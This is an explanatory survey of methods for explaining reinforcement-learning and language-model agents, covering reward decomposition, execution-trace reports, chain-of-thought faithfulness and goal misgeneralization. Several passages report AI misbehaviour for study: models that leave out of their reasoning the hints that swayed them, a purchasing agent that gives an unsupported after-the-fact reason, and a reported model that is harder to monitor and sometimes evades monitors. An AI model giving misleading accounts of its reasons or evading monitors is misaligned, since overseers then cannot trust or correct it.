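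The guarantee holds only for agents that store their values in a table. Yau and colleagues also trained neural networks to approximate the map, but an approximate map may not match the action values, and they warn that people could attribute the wrong intention to the agent. Their largest example had only 500 states. The word "intention" also overstates what the map shows, because the map lists everything that the agent expects to pass through. A corridor that the robot has to use can stand out as much as the patient at the end of it.

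The impossibility result applies only to what people can infer from value estimates. Bush and colleagues instead decoded a Sokoban agent's plans from its internal activations after training. The proof does not settle whether this works for a particular network, so that has to be tested by experiment.

### When the rewards arrive

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, record less than a belief map does, but their method works on larger problems. The network predicts each of the next $N$ rewards separately, with one more output for everything after that:

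$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^i r_{t+i+1}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_{t+i+1}\right]$$

In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two action values are similar, at 3.26 for flying up and 3.52 for flying down. The separate predictions of discounted reward at each time step are [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26] for up and [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81] for down. Both routes earn 4 points, but the drone prefers the coins because they come sooner.

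As with the belief map, nobody can recover these predictions from the total, so Towers and colleagues trained new agents to match the choices of existing agents for three Atari games while learning the longer list of predictions. In the runs with reported final scores, the new agents did slightly better than the originals (399 against 387 in Breakout, for example). Training was about 10% slower. An explanation produced this way describes the new agent and applies to the original only as far as the two behave alike.

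The predictions allow fairly precise comparisons. In the submarine game Seaquest, the predicted reward came sooner if the agent fired immediately than if it waited, but the predictions were the same after that, so the choice affected only when the agent scored. In Breakout, Towers and colleagues made separate saliency maps for rewards at different distances. The ball mattered most for the next reward, and the remaining bricks mattered more for a reward 40 steps away. Towers and colleagues did not test these explanations on users.

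*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the value by both time and component, so people can see what each future reward is for as well as when it is expected. For the hospital robot, this would show a safety penalty in two steps and a delivery reward in ten.

### The probability of success

People who know nothing about reinforcement learning may find all these numbers hard to use. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) prefer to explain an action by its chance of reaching the goal, for example 73.6% for going left. They propose three ways to obtain this figure.

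The simplest method records each action the robot takes in each state and whether the attempt succeeded. It estimates an action's probability of success in a state by dividing the number of times the action was part of a successful attempt by the number of times the robot took it there. The record needs more memory as training continues. It also includes the robot's early mistakes, so the estimate can understate how well the robot does once trained.

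Another way is to learn the probability alongside the action values, with an update that replaces the reward with a success flag $\varphi$:

$$P(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow P(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\varphi_{t+1} + P(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - P(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The flag is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. There is no discount factor, because a success counts the same however long it takes. This method needs only one extra table, or a second neural network for larger problems.

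The cheapest way is to convert the action value with a formula. If a successful robot receives a single final reward $R^T$, then:

$$\hat{P} = (1-\sigma)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R^T} + 1\right)$$

The parameter $\sigma$ represents how unpredictable the robot's movements are, and the method limits the result to between 0 and 1. Cruz and colleagues tested all three approaches on a simulated robot crossing six rooms, some with exits that ended the attempt. They also applied the formula to a robot arm that sorted objects from camera images. They report that the two methods that need fewer resources gave results close to those of the memory-based method.

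That agreement is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because the researchers chose its shape to fit the other two methods. The formula also can't distinguish a distant reward from a risky one. Suppose the hospital robot is certain to deliver its medicine, but the reward is discounted 20 times on the way. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action value is $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ of the final reward, and the formula gives a 54% chance of success. A robot with a 12% chance of succeeding on its next move would have the same action value, and so the same 54%. The learned probability avoids this error, so it is the better choice where developers can still change the training.

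### Counterfactual and experiential explanations

Even a correct probability does not tell the hospital's staff what they could change. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the situation that would have led to a different action, such as "If there had been fewer than ten people in the lobby, the robot would have crossed it". To produce one, a program starts from the current state $s$ and searches for the nearest state $s'$ in which the policy chooses the alternative $a'$:

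$$s' = \arg\min_{x}\; \mathrm{distance}(s,x) \quad \text{such that} \quad \pi(x) = a'$$

A counterfactual method may have to generate a new image if the agent sees images. Milani and colleagues describe related work by Rupprecht and colleagues that searches for situations of a chosen kind, such as those where the agent predicts it will do badly, so that a developer can watch how the agent behaves in them. Saulières, citing an earlier survey, notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in research on these agents.

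The counterfactual that the program finds depends on how it measures distance. Moving one person by a metre and changing a few pixels may both count as "small" changes, but the second could produce a scene that never occurs in a real hospital. Like an exact set of rules, a counterfactual shows where a decision changes but not why.

An experiential explanation traces an agent's behaviour to events in its training. Milani and colleagues cite a method by Gottesman and colleagues that looks for individual training steps whose removal would greatly change the agent's value estimates for its starting states. Suppose the hospital robot's low estimate for the lobby depends almost entirely on three collisions during one simulated evening. Its developers would learn that the robot has little evidence about the lobby at other times of day.

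This kind of explanation shows where an estimate came from, but not what the robot is trying to achieve. It also may not show how to fix a problem. Another method records the training experiences behind individual decisions, but Milani and colleagues say it remains unclear how to change the training to remove an unwanted behaviour.

### What the methods assume about the reward

Suppose the correct ward always had an open door in the hospital robot's simulator, and the robot learned to deliver medicine to wherever a door was open. What an explanation would reveal about this learned behaviour depends on what information the method takes from the reward.

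| Method | What it takes from the reward | What it would report about a trip to the wrong open door |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | Named components and their predicted values | The trip has a high "delivery" value |
| Policy summary | Action values, to select clips | The trip, if the robot's estimates mark it as important |
| Simulated consequences | Action values, to build the alternative | The robot reaches the wrong ward, if its concepts include wards |
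| Belief map | Action values, to predict the next action | Places that the robot learned to expect in training |
| Rewards over time | Predicted rewards | A large reward on arrival |
| Learned success probability | Nothing directly, since a success flag replaces it | A high chance of success, if all the training had the correct door open |
| Counterfactual | Nothing directly, since it tests the policy | The robot would have gone elsewhere if the door had been closed |

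If the robot chooses by its action values, the high "delivery" value helps cause the trip. But the label comes from the designer's reward function, and the robot's estimate now responds to open doors. A chart that calls this estimate "delivery" therefore shows the goal the designer intended instead of the one the robot learned.

The problem is worse for agents that do not choose by action values. Towers and colleagues note that some training algorithms, including the widely used PPO, use value estimates to help the policy learn. After training, the policy can run without them, so an explanation based on those estimates may describe something the policy does not pursue. For example, the value estimates of Langosco and colleagues' coin agent favoured a location, while its policy made it run to the right.

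Developers can test for both problems by putting the robot in situations where the open door and the correct ward are in different places. If the robot keeps predicting a delivery reward at the open door and no reward arrives, its value estimates are wrong. If the estimates are correctly higher for the closed door but the robot still goes to the open one, the estimates do not explain its behaviour.

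## Language-model agents and their own accounts

Unlike a learned policy that steers a robot, an agent built on a language model can give reasons for its actions. It can also describe its goal in ordinary words and answer follow-up questions. However, a stated reason explains an action only if it influenced that action. Language models learn to produce plausible text, and the most plausible reason for an action is not always the one that led to it.

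### Three records of one purchase

Suppose an office manager asks a purchasing agent for the cheapest projector under £600 that will arrive by Friday. The agent's log has five entries.

| Entry | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search result | A costs £420, B costs £480, and C costs £560 and has a "Recommended" label |
| 2 | Product page for C | £560, arrives on Thursday |
| 3 | Written reasoning | C is the cheapest projector that will arrive by Friday |
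| 4 | Action | Orders C |
| 5 | Reply when the manager asks why | C was the cheapest option that met the deadline |

Entry 3 is written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, which the model produces before it acts. The model takes this text as input when it chooses the next action, so the text can influence that choice. Entry 5 is a justification written after the agent placed the order, so it can't have influenced the order. The software that runs the agent recorded the searches, pages and orders, so those entries show what happened regardless of what the model wrote. The whole log is called the execution trace.

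The reasoning and the justification are consistent with each other and with the order. But the agent never opened the pages for A and B, so it had no delivery dates for them and could not have determined that C was the cheapest projector that would arrive in time.

Many users would not see the log, and some would see only a summary of the reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a provider's summary may remove doubts and changes of mind, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

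### Explaining a run from its trace

Real traces can run to hundreds of pages, so few people will read them. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, turn a trace into a structured report and then into a short explanation for the user. Their method has six steps:

1. Convert the log into a standard sequence of actions and observations, keeping what the agent wrote apart from what its tools returned.
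2. Have a language model split the user's goal into requirements that someone could check separately. For the projector, these are that it costs less than £600, that it arrives by Friday, and that no cheaper one qualifies.
3. At each step, have the language model propose which requirements the agent now treats as settled, judging by its next action, and what evidence the trace contains for each. Every proposal must point to a particular place in the trace.
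4. Use ordinary code to discard proposals that point to nothing or to the wrong kind of entry. An optional check asks whether the cited text really implies the requirement.
5. Apply fixed rules to compare the agent's behaviour with the evidence, and label each requirement.
6. Have a language model put the report into words, using only what the report contains.

The labels depend on three yes-or-no questions.

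| Does the agent treat the requirement as settled? | Evidence in its own text? | Evidence from its tools? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |
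| No | No | No | Genuine gap |

C's product page supports the requirements for price and delivery. No tool result supports the requirement that no cheaper projector qualifies, but the agent's own reasoning asserts it. The method can count this reasoning as evidence, so it could label the requirement "self grounded", which Vineis and colleagues classify as a match between behaviour and evidence. If the log had left out the reasoning, the label would have been "ungrounded". Anyone using these reports to catch unsupported claims should therefore check self-grounded requirements as well.

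Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents that answered questions with the help of tools such as web search. Human annotators wrote structured reference reports for 32 of the traces. The method reproduced 82% of the entries in these reports on average, compared with 6% when the same language model filled in the whole report from a single prompt. An entry counted as wrong if even one label or pointer was wrong, so the single-prompt reports could still contain much correct information despite the 6% score.

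Human raters also compared the final explanations with ones that the language model wrote directly from the trace. On 26 traces with both kinds, they rated the new method's explanation higher overall 22 times and the same four times. Direct prompting failed to produce an explanation for 18% of the 548 traces, even after 20 attempts, in some cases because the trace was too long for the model. When a different language model rated 23 of the direct explanations, it approved 83% of them, while people approved only 22%. Automatic ratings may therefore be a poor measure of an explanation's quality.

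The human comparison used only 12 questions, and every task was question answering. The method also can't report anything missing from the log. Its report would show that the agent had no grounds for calling C the cheapest qualifying projector, but not why the agent chose C.

### Finding the earlier event that mattered

Trajectory attribution addresses that question by ranking the earlier parts of a run by how much they contributed to a later action. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues tests attribution methods on runs from three existing sets of agent tests. Each run has one labelled root cause, and some include attempts to manipulate the agent. The methods rank components such as users' messages, stored memories, and tool calls with their results.

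For some unsafe actions, the language model that labelled the root causes also labelled intermediate components. An "attack chain" contains the components that passed the harmful influence along, and an "execution chain" contains those through which the agent carried out the action. Code checked that the labels were in a possible order, and a language model checked whether they made sense. Chen and colleagues also report human review, but their description of the checking procedure does not mention it.

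They tested the piece-by-piece method that Qian and colleagues used and a simpler one that removes each component in turn. If $y$ is the text of the action, $|y|$ is its length in tokens (words or parts of words) and $\tau$ is everything before it, the removal score for component $c_i$ is:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|y|}\left[\log p(y \mid \tau) - \log p(y \mid \tau \setminus c_i)\right]$$

A high score means the action becomes much less likely without that component. The table gives the share of runs in which each method ranked the labelled cause first.

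| Behaviour to explain | Runs scored | Revealing components in order | Removing one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 409 | 62% | 37% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34% | 54% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 409 | 15% | 70% |
| All | 1,349 | 37% | 54% |

The removal method ranked the cause first much more often when the cause came immediately before the action than when something came between them. The rates were 85% and 37% of runs for unsafe actions, and 100% and 12% for ordinary tasks. One likely reason is that an agent often repeats the user's instruction in its later steps, so removing the original leaves a copy behind.

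The removal method was also better at finding how an agent carried out an unsafe action than where the influence came from. Its three highest-ranked components included 64% to 90% of the execution chain, depending on the set of tests, but only 21% to 29% of the attack chain. These scores measure agreement with labels, and Chen and colleagues accept that some runs may have other plausible explanations.

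For the projector order, the removal method would probably rank the written reasoning first, because it names C just before the agent orders it. The manager would still not know where that reasoning came from, so her engineers would need to run the attribution again with the reasoning as the target. This second run might rank the search result first. Because the search result contains both the prices and the "Recommended" label, the engineers would have to remove each separately to see which one influenced the reasoning.

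### Do models mention what influenced them?

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a known influence to the prompt. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they assume the hint influenced it and check whether the model acknowledges this in its reasoning. When Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

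Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 openly released reasoning models, trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The 41,832 runs used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints changed the answer as intended in 10,276 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with their size.

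DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment. His own data show how much the judge matters, because he scored the same cases in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases and passed the rest to three language models.

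| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the program and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

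Suppose a model writes that a professor favours B, says it will work the problem out for itself, and then arrives at B. The program would count this as an acknowledgment, but Claude might not. Even by the program's more generous count, the reasoning left out the hint in 17% of cases. The figure depends on what counts as acknowledging an influence, so a percentage for a model's faithfulness means little without the scoring rule.

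Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords. On average, the hint was mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He interprets this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked only for an answer, not for what influenced it. Either way, a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

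*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also reason unfaithfully on standard questions, without planted hints. One sign of this is that a model argues for the same answer to two questions that logically require different ones. Reasoning models show some progress. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mention the cues that influence them significantly more often than other models do.

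### From written reasoning to action

A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, so these tests may underestimate how faithful an agent's reasoning is when it needs that reasoning for its task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence from agents in text-based grid worlds. When the researchers gave an agent the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision and forced it to act, its action followed the inserted reasoning, so the written text helped determine what the agent did in that setting.

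Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and tested separately whether an agent did what it had decided to do and whether that decision followed from its own reasoning. Before each move, the agent wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even, the rule it would apply and its decision.

The agents nearly always carried out their stated decisions. When the decision had its own labelled line, Claude Haiku 4.5 did something else 0.7% of the time. A simpler program that inferred the decision from phrases in the reasoning gave a rate of 26.4%, mostly because it treated options the agent had only considered as decisions.

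The decisions themselves were less reliable. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning and needed 16.7%. Its stated rule was to raise if its estimate exceeded the needed chance by more than five points, but it decided only to call, because the hand had "marginal strength". Haiku misapplied its rule in this way in 218 of the 653 wrong decisions that Wang could classify, and in all but one of those 218 it chose a more cautious move than the rule required. The other wrong decisions came from poor estimates or were borderline.

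Explaining those moves by quoting the rule would therefore have been wrong, even though the agent's reasoning included the rule. The agent's caution explains them better. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut these mistakes from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. The pattern varies between models, and misapplied rules accounted for only 8% of classifiable errors by DeepSeek-Reasoner, another model Wang tested.

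### Testing the purchasing agent's reason

The manager's engineers can now check the projector order in several ways. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that involves changing a factor the model called decisive in its reasoning and checking whether its behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. The engineers rerun the purchase in a copy of the shop, ten times for each change because the agent's output varies. Suppose they get these results.

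| Check | Result | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the stated decision with the action | The agent decided on C and ordered C | No problem |
| Ask the agent again why it chose C | It repeats that C was the cheapest in time | No problem |
| Look for evidence in the trace | No delivery dates for A or B | The agent had no grounds for its claim |
| Show in the search results that A arrives on Thursday | It still orders C in nine runs | Price and delivery did not decide the choice |
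| Move the "Recommended" label to B | It orders B in eight runs | The label had a strong influence |

The trace shows that the agent's stated reason lacked support, but the agent might have carelessly assumed that cheaper projectors take longer to arrive. Only the reruns rule this out, because the agent kept ordering C after it could see that A would arrive in time. They also show the manager what to fix. She could tell a careless agent to check every delivery date, but an agent drawn to recommended products might check them all and still order C.

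### Can a monitor use the reasoning?

Companies that run many agents can't rerun every purchase, so some use automatic monitors that read the agents' reasoning for signs of trouble. Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable if a particular kind of monitor can detect it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline. They argue that monitorability and faithfulness need separate evidence.

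In one study, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a pattern in the model's activations associated with identifying a flaw, and removed it. Removing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning reflected something the model used. Three other language models, given the code and the right answer, then judged whether DeepSeek's analyses were correct, partly correct or incorrect. Their majority judgement matched the human label 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time.

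Across this and two larger models, the monitors recognized only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses, even though they had all the information they needed. In a second study, a monitor could detect when a hint had changed a model's answer, but so could a rule that used only the final answer, so the monitor's success was not evidence that the reasoning had helped.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail even when the model needs to write it out to do a difficult task. This challenges the hope that such a model will have to reveal what it is doing, though the paper tested only harmless behaviours in models with at most 31 billion parameters.

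OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such tests, and that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. But the model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decrease in monitorability in the standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial". Better behaviour alone would not explain the decrease, because these evaluations measure how much a model's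 reasoning reveals about misbehaviour. OpenAI concludes that it also needs ways to check a model's alignment without relying on its written reasoning.

Monitorability could fall further. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists three possible causes: training that pressures a model to satisfy a monitor, written reasoning that accidentally affects the model's grades, and reasoning that takes place without words. It adds a fourth, rewards that do not match what the developer wanted. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same network layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each word. Several safety researchers told the magazine they feared that other companies would copy and extend the design until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

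### Agentic interpretability

All these methods treat the model as something to inspect. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose agentic interpretability, in which the model helps a person understand it over a long conversation. The model offers explanations without waiting for the right question and keeps track of what the person knows and where she is confused, while she builds a better picture of how it works.

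Kim and colleagues compare the model to a teacher who judges success by what the student learns. A chess program based on a language model, for example, could work out which ideas a player is ready for and set puzzles that lead the player to a strategy no human has used. A model trained on a project's experiments, code and discussions could point developers to patterns they had missed. Kim and colleagues fear that people will otherwise fall behind as models improve, and they want to develop these methods while models are still largely cooperative.

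Their examples are hypothetical. They acknowledge that testing the idea will be hard, and suggest measuring practical results, such as whether developers find faults faster. One difficulty is that the user's replies are part of the method, so two users may have quite different conversations and learn different things.

Kim and colleagues also accept that agentic interpretability may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives people. For high-stakes uses, such as audits for hidden objectives, they think inspecting the network directly may work better. But a model doesn't have to be deceptive to explain itself wrongly. The purchasing agent could be cooperative and still say that it chose C on price and delivery, because those are the reasons people usually give for a purchase. Its explanation could even get worse if it understood the manager better, since it would know which reason she was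 likely to accept.

Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers could make the conversation more reliable by changing parts of a model's network while talking to it, and comparing its explanations with the effects of those changes. The manager's engineers could do something similar without changing the network. Before moving the "Recommended" label to B, they could ask the agent which projector it would order. If it predicts C and then orders B, its account of its own reasons is wrong, whether or not it meant to mislead them.

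## Avoiding unintended behaviour

Developers have the most to gain from knowing an agent's goal before they release it, while they can still retrain it or hold it back. The argument that explanations can give them this knowledge has three premises:

1. Good performance in training is compatible with several learned goals.
2. Those goals lead to different behaviour only in situations that training did not cover.
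3. An explanation that reveals the learned goal warns developers before release, whereas a test score from familiar situations cannot.

Experiments support the claims about learned goals well, but it is less clear that current explanations reveal those goals to the people who need to know them.

### A travel assistant with the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) gives a small example in which all three premises hold. An assistant learns to book flights from the choices of its user, Alice. It scores a flight by adding one weight for each unit of cost, another for each stop and a third if the flight is at night. Alice's weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most. The assistant learns 1, −5 and 2, so it favours expensive flights and night flights.

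In one of the training examples, Alice chooses between three flights:

| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights give the non-stop flight the higher score, and they lead to the same choice in the other training example too. The assistant would get full marks on a test made up of similar choices. But suppose it has to choose between two non-stop flights, a daytime one that costs 4 and a night one that costs 9. Alice would take the daytime flight, which scores −4 against −12 with her weights, but the assistant would book the night flight, which scores 11 against 4 with its own.

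Anyone who read the three weights would notice the problem before the assistant booked anything. A neural network has no such list, so its developers need another way to find problems before it acts.

Shah and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new situation is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. A model is capable of a task if developers can get it to perform the task well with a little tuning. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, an observer can view it as pursuing that goal well. As in Dennett's account, the model need not represent the goal internally.

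This fault differs from a badly chosen reward. The delivery robot earns full reward for leaving a parcel on the right customer's empty doorstep, but none for taking it to a neighbour's lit porch.

It also differs from a breakdown, as another of their examples shows. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, often with an expert partner to follow. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it broke down and got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed this partner and collected one penalty after another. It did much worse than an agent moving at random, even though its past reward was one of its inputs.

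### Moving the coin

Shah and colleagues point out that researchers designed many of the known examples to go wrong, so these examples show that goal misgeneralization can happen but not how often. The best-known example is an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels of a game called CoinRun. The enemies and obstacles changed from level to level, but the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to run to the right.

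They then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agents ran past the coin in later tests, and more randomization helped further.

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often it would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than that, so the coin seems to have had some influence. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible. They also found that training with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough to make an agent collect coins throughout the level.

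The agent might have been heading for the wall beside the coin rather than simply running to the right. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it each of the 114 times it got there. In a different game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape.

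Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to tell a misdirected agent from a broken one. For a trajectory $\tau$, they compare two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The formula on the left assumes that the agent pursues some reward function $R$, and the one on the right that it is a "device", a fixed rule $d$ that maps observations to actions without pursuing a goal. The weights $\eta$ are the prior plausibilities of each reward function or rule. If the agent earns little reward but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher on average, this counts as goal misgeneralization.

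They checked the definition on artificial trajectories in a small maze. Routes that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for routes that were mostly random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where it is also hard to list the plausible goals.

### Agents that fail at easier games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested whether agents trained on Atari games could cope with simpler versions of those games. In one, a chicken has to cross a road where every car has stopped. In another, the opponent in Pong stands still while the ball travels towards the agent.

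The researchers compared agents with about 130 people on 15 games. The people practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes and then played the easier version. They did better on the easier version in 13 games, slightly worse in one and clearly worse in Ms. Pacman, where the maze had changed. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard learning methods, still lost more than half of its performance on the easier versions of 10 of the 15 games.

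In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can use the paddle to work out where the ball is. This shortcut fails when the opponent stands still. A saliency map would not have revealed the shortcut, because it highlights the ball and both paddles, as people would expect from an agent that plays properly. Blüml and colleagues argue that only changing the game exposes such shortcuts.

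The comparison probably favours the human players, because they always played the easier version last, when they had had more practice. More importantly, a lower score does not show that an agent has a different goal. The Pong agent may still have the goal of returning the ball but have a poor way of finding it, which Shah and colleagues would call a failure of capability. These tests are good evidence that agents can do well in training by relying on things that later change, but weaker evidence that the agents have learned the wrong goals.

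### Predicting goals from training

Developers might be able to predict which goal an agent will learn without inspecting the agent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents again with another object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tried 276 pairs, including colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training.

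The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give every object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the agent more often chose the object with the higher score. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first round persisted after the second.

To explain this, Brown and Young assume that each feature has a value and that an agent's attraction to an object is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises those values until the sum reaches a fixed level, $V$. In the simplest version, where all features learn at the same rate, the update is:

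$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{w} + \frac{V - \phi \cdot \mathbf{w}}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ lists the values of the features, and $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the training object and a 0 for the others. Suppose $V$ is 4 and all the values start at 0.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 3 | 2 | 1 |
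| Red diamonds only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

After both rounds, the agent is strongly attracted to red diamonds, so it does well on its latest task. But in a maze with a blue cross and a blue diamond, it tends to choose the cross. When the second round began, the agent's attraction to red was already half of what the task required, so that round did not need to make diamonds much more attractive. A developer who tested the agent only on red diamonds would not discover this preference.

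In the full model, features can be learned at different rates and can affect one another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one round of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two rounds better than the simpler models they tried. A version that ignored the order of the rounds did nearly as well, so the order seems to have had a fairly small effect.

Developers could use a forecast like this to decide what to check before they have examined the agent. But the forecasting model learned from data on many similar agents, all with the same type of network and at most two rounds of training. Large language models go through several different kinds of training, and their developers do not have hundreds of comparable models to learn from.

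### Can people identify a goal from an explanation?

An explanation can warn of unintended behaviour only if its reader can work out the agent's goal. Researchers often ask people whether an explanation was clear or satisfying instead of testing whether they can do this. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such answers show people's opinions of the explanation, not whether it achieved its purpose. The answers may also depend heavily on how the question is worded and who takes part.

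One recommended way to evaluate explanations is to measure what people can do with them. Researchers could ask participants to predict an agent's next action, its next sub-goal or its overall goal, or to find a change to the situation that would alter its choice. Predicting the next action is easy to test but reveals little about a long-term strategy. Testing whether people can identify a goal requires several agents trained with different reward functions. This test is also unsuitable for explanations that state the goal directly, because they would give away the answer.

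Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran this test with 100 people. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make edible, and a third for every moment it stayed alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so its best strategy was to lose its lives as fast as possible.

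Each participant answered four questions about each of four kinds of explanation. For each question, they chose which of the four listed goals they thought the agent had and rated their confidence, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the table, an answer is confident if the participant chose "confident" or "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident answers, out of 400 | Confident answers that were correct |
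|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 271 | 57% |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 180 | 37% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% |
| Saliency map for its next action | 22.5% | 188 | 24% |

Towers and colleagues conclude that only the video helped people identify every goal more often than chance. Their accuracy with the video ranged from 40.5% for the agent that ate dots to 69.3% for the agent that ate pills and ghosts. People often mistook the dot-eating agent for the other, probably because the two agents' strategies overlap.

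Most of the reward forecast's advantage came from the agent that tried to lose its lives, which people identified 50.5% of the time. This was the only agent with negative expected rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. For the other goals, people's accuracy with the forecast was close to chance.

When participants read descriptions of an agent's next action, they did well only at identifying the goal of the agent that tried to survive, with 46.5% of answers correct. But they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, when only 100 were about that agent. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to stay alive or eat dots. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For the agent trying to lose its lives, the most common answer was that it was trying to eat dots.

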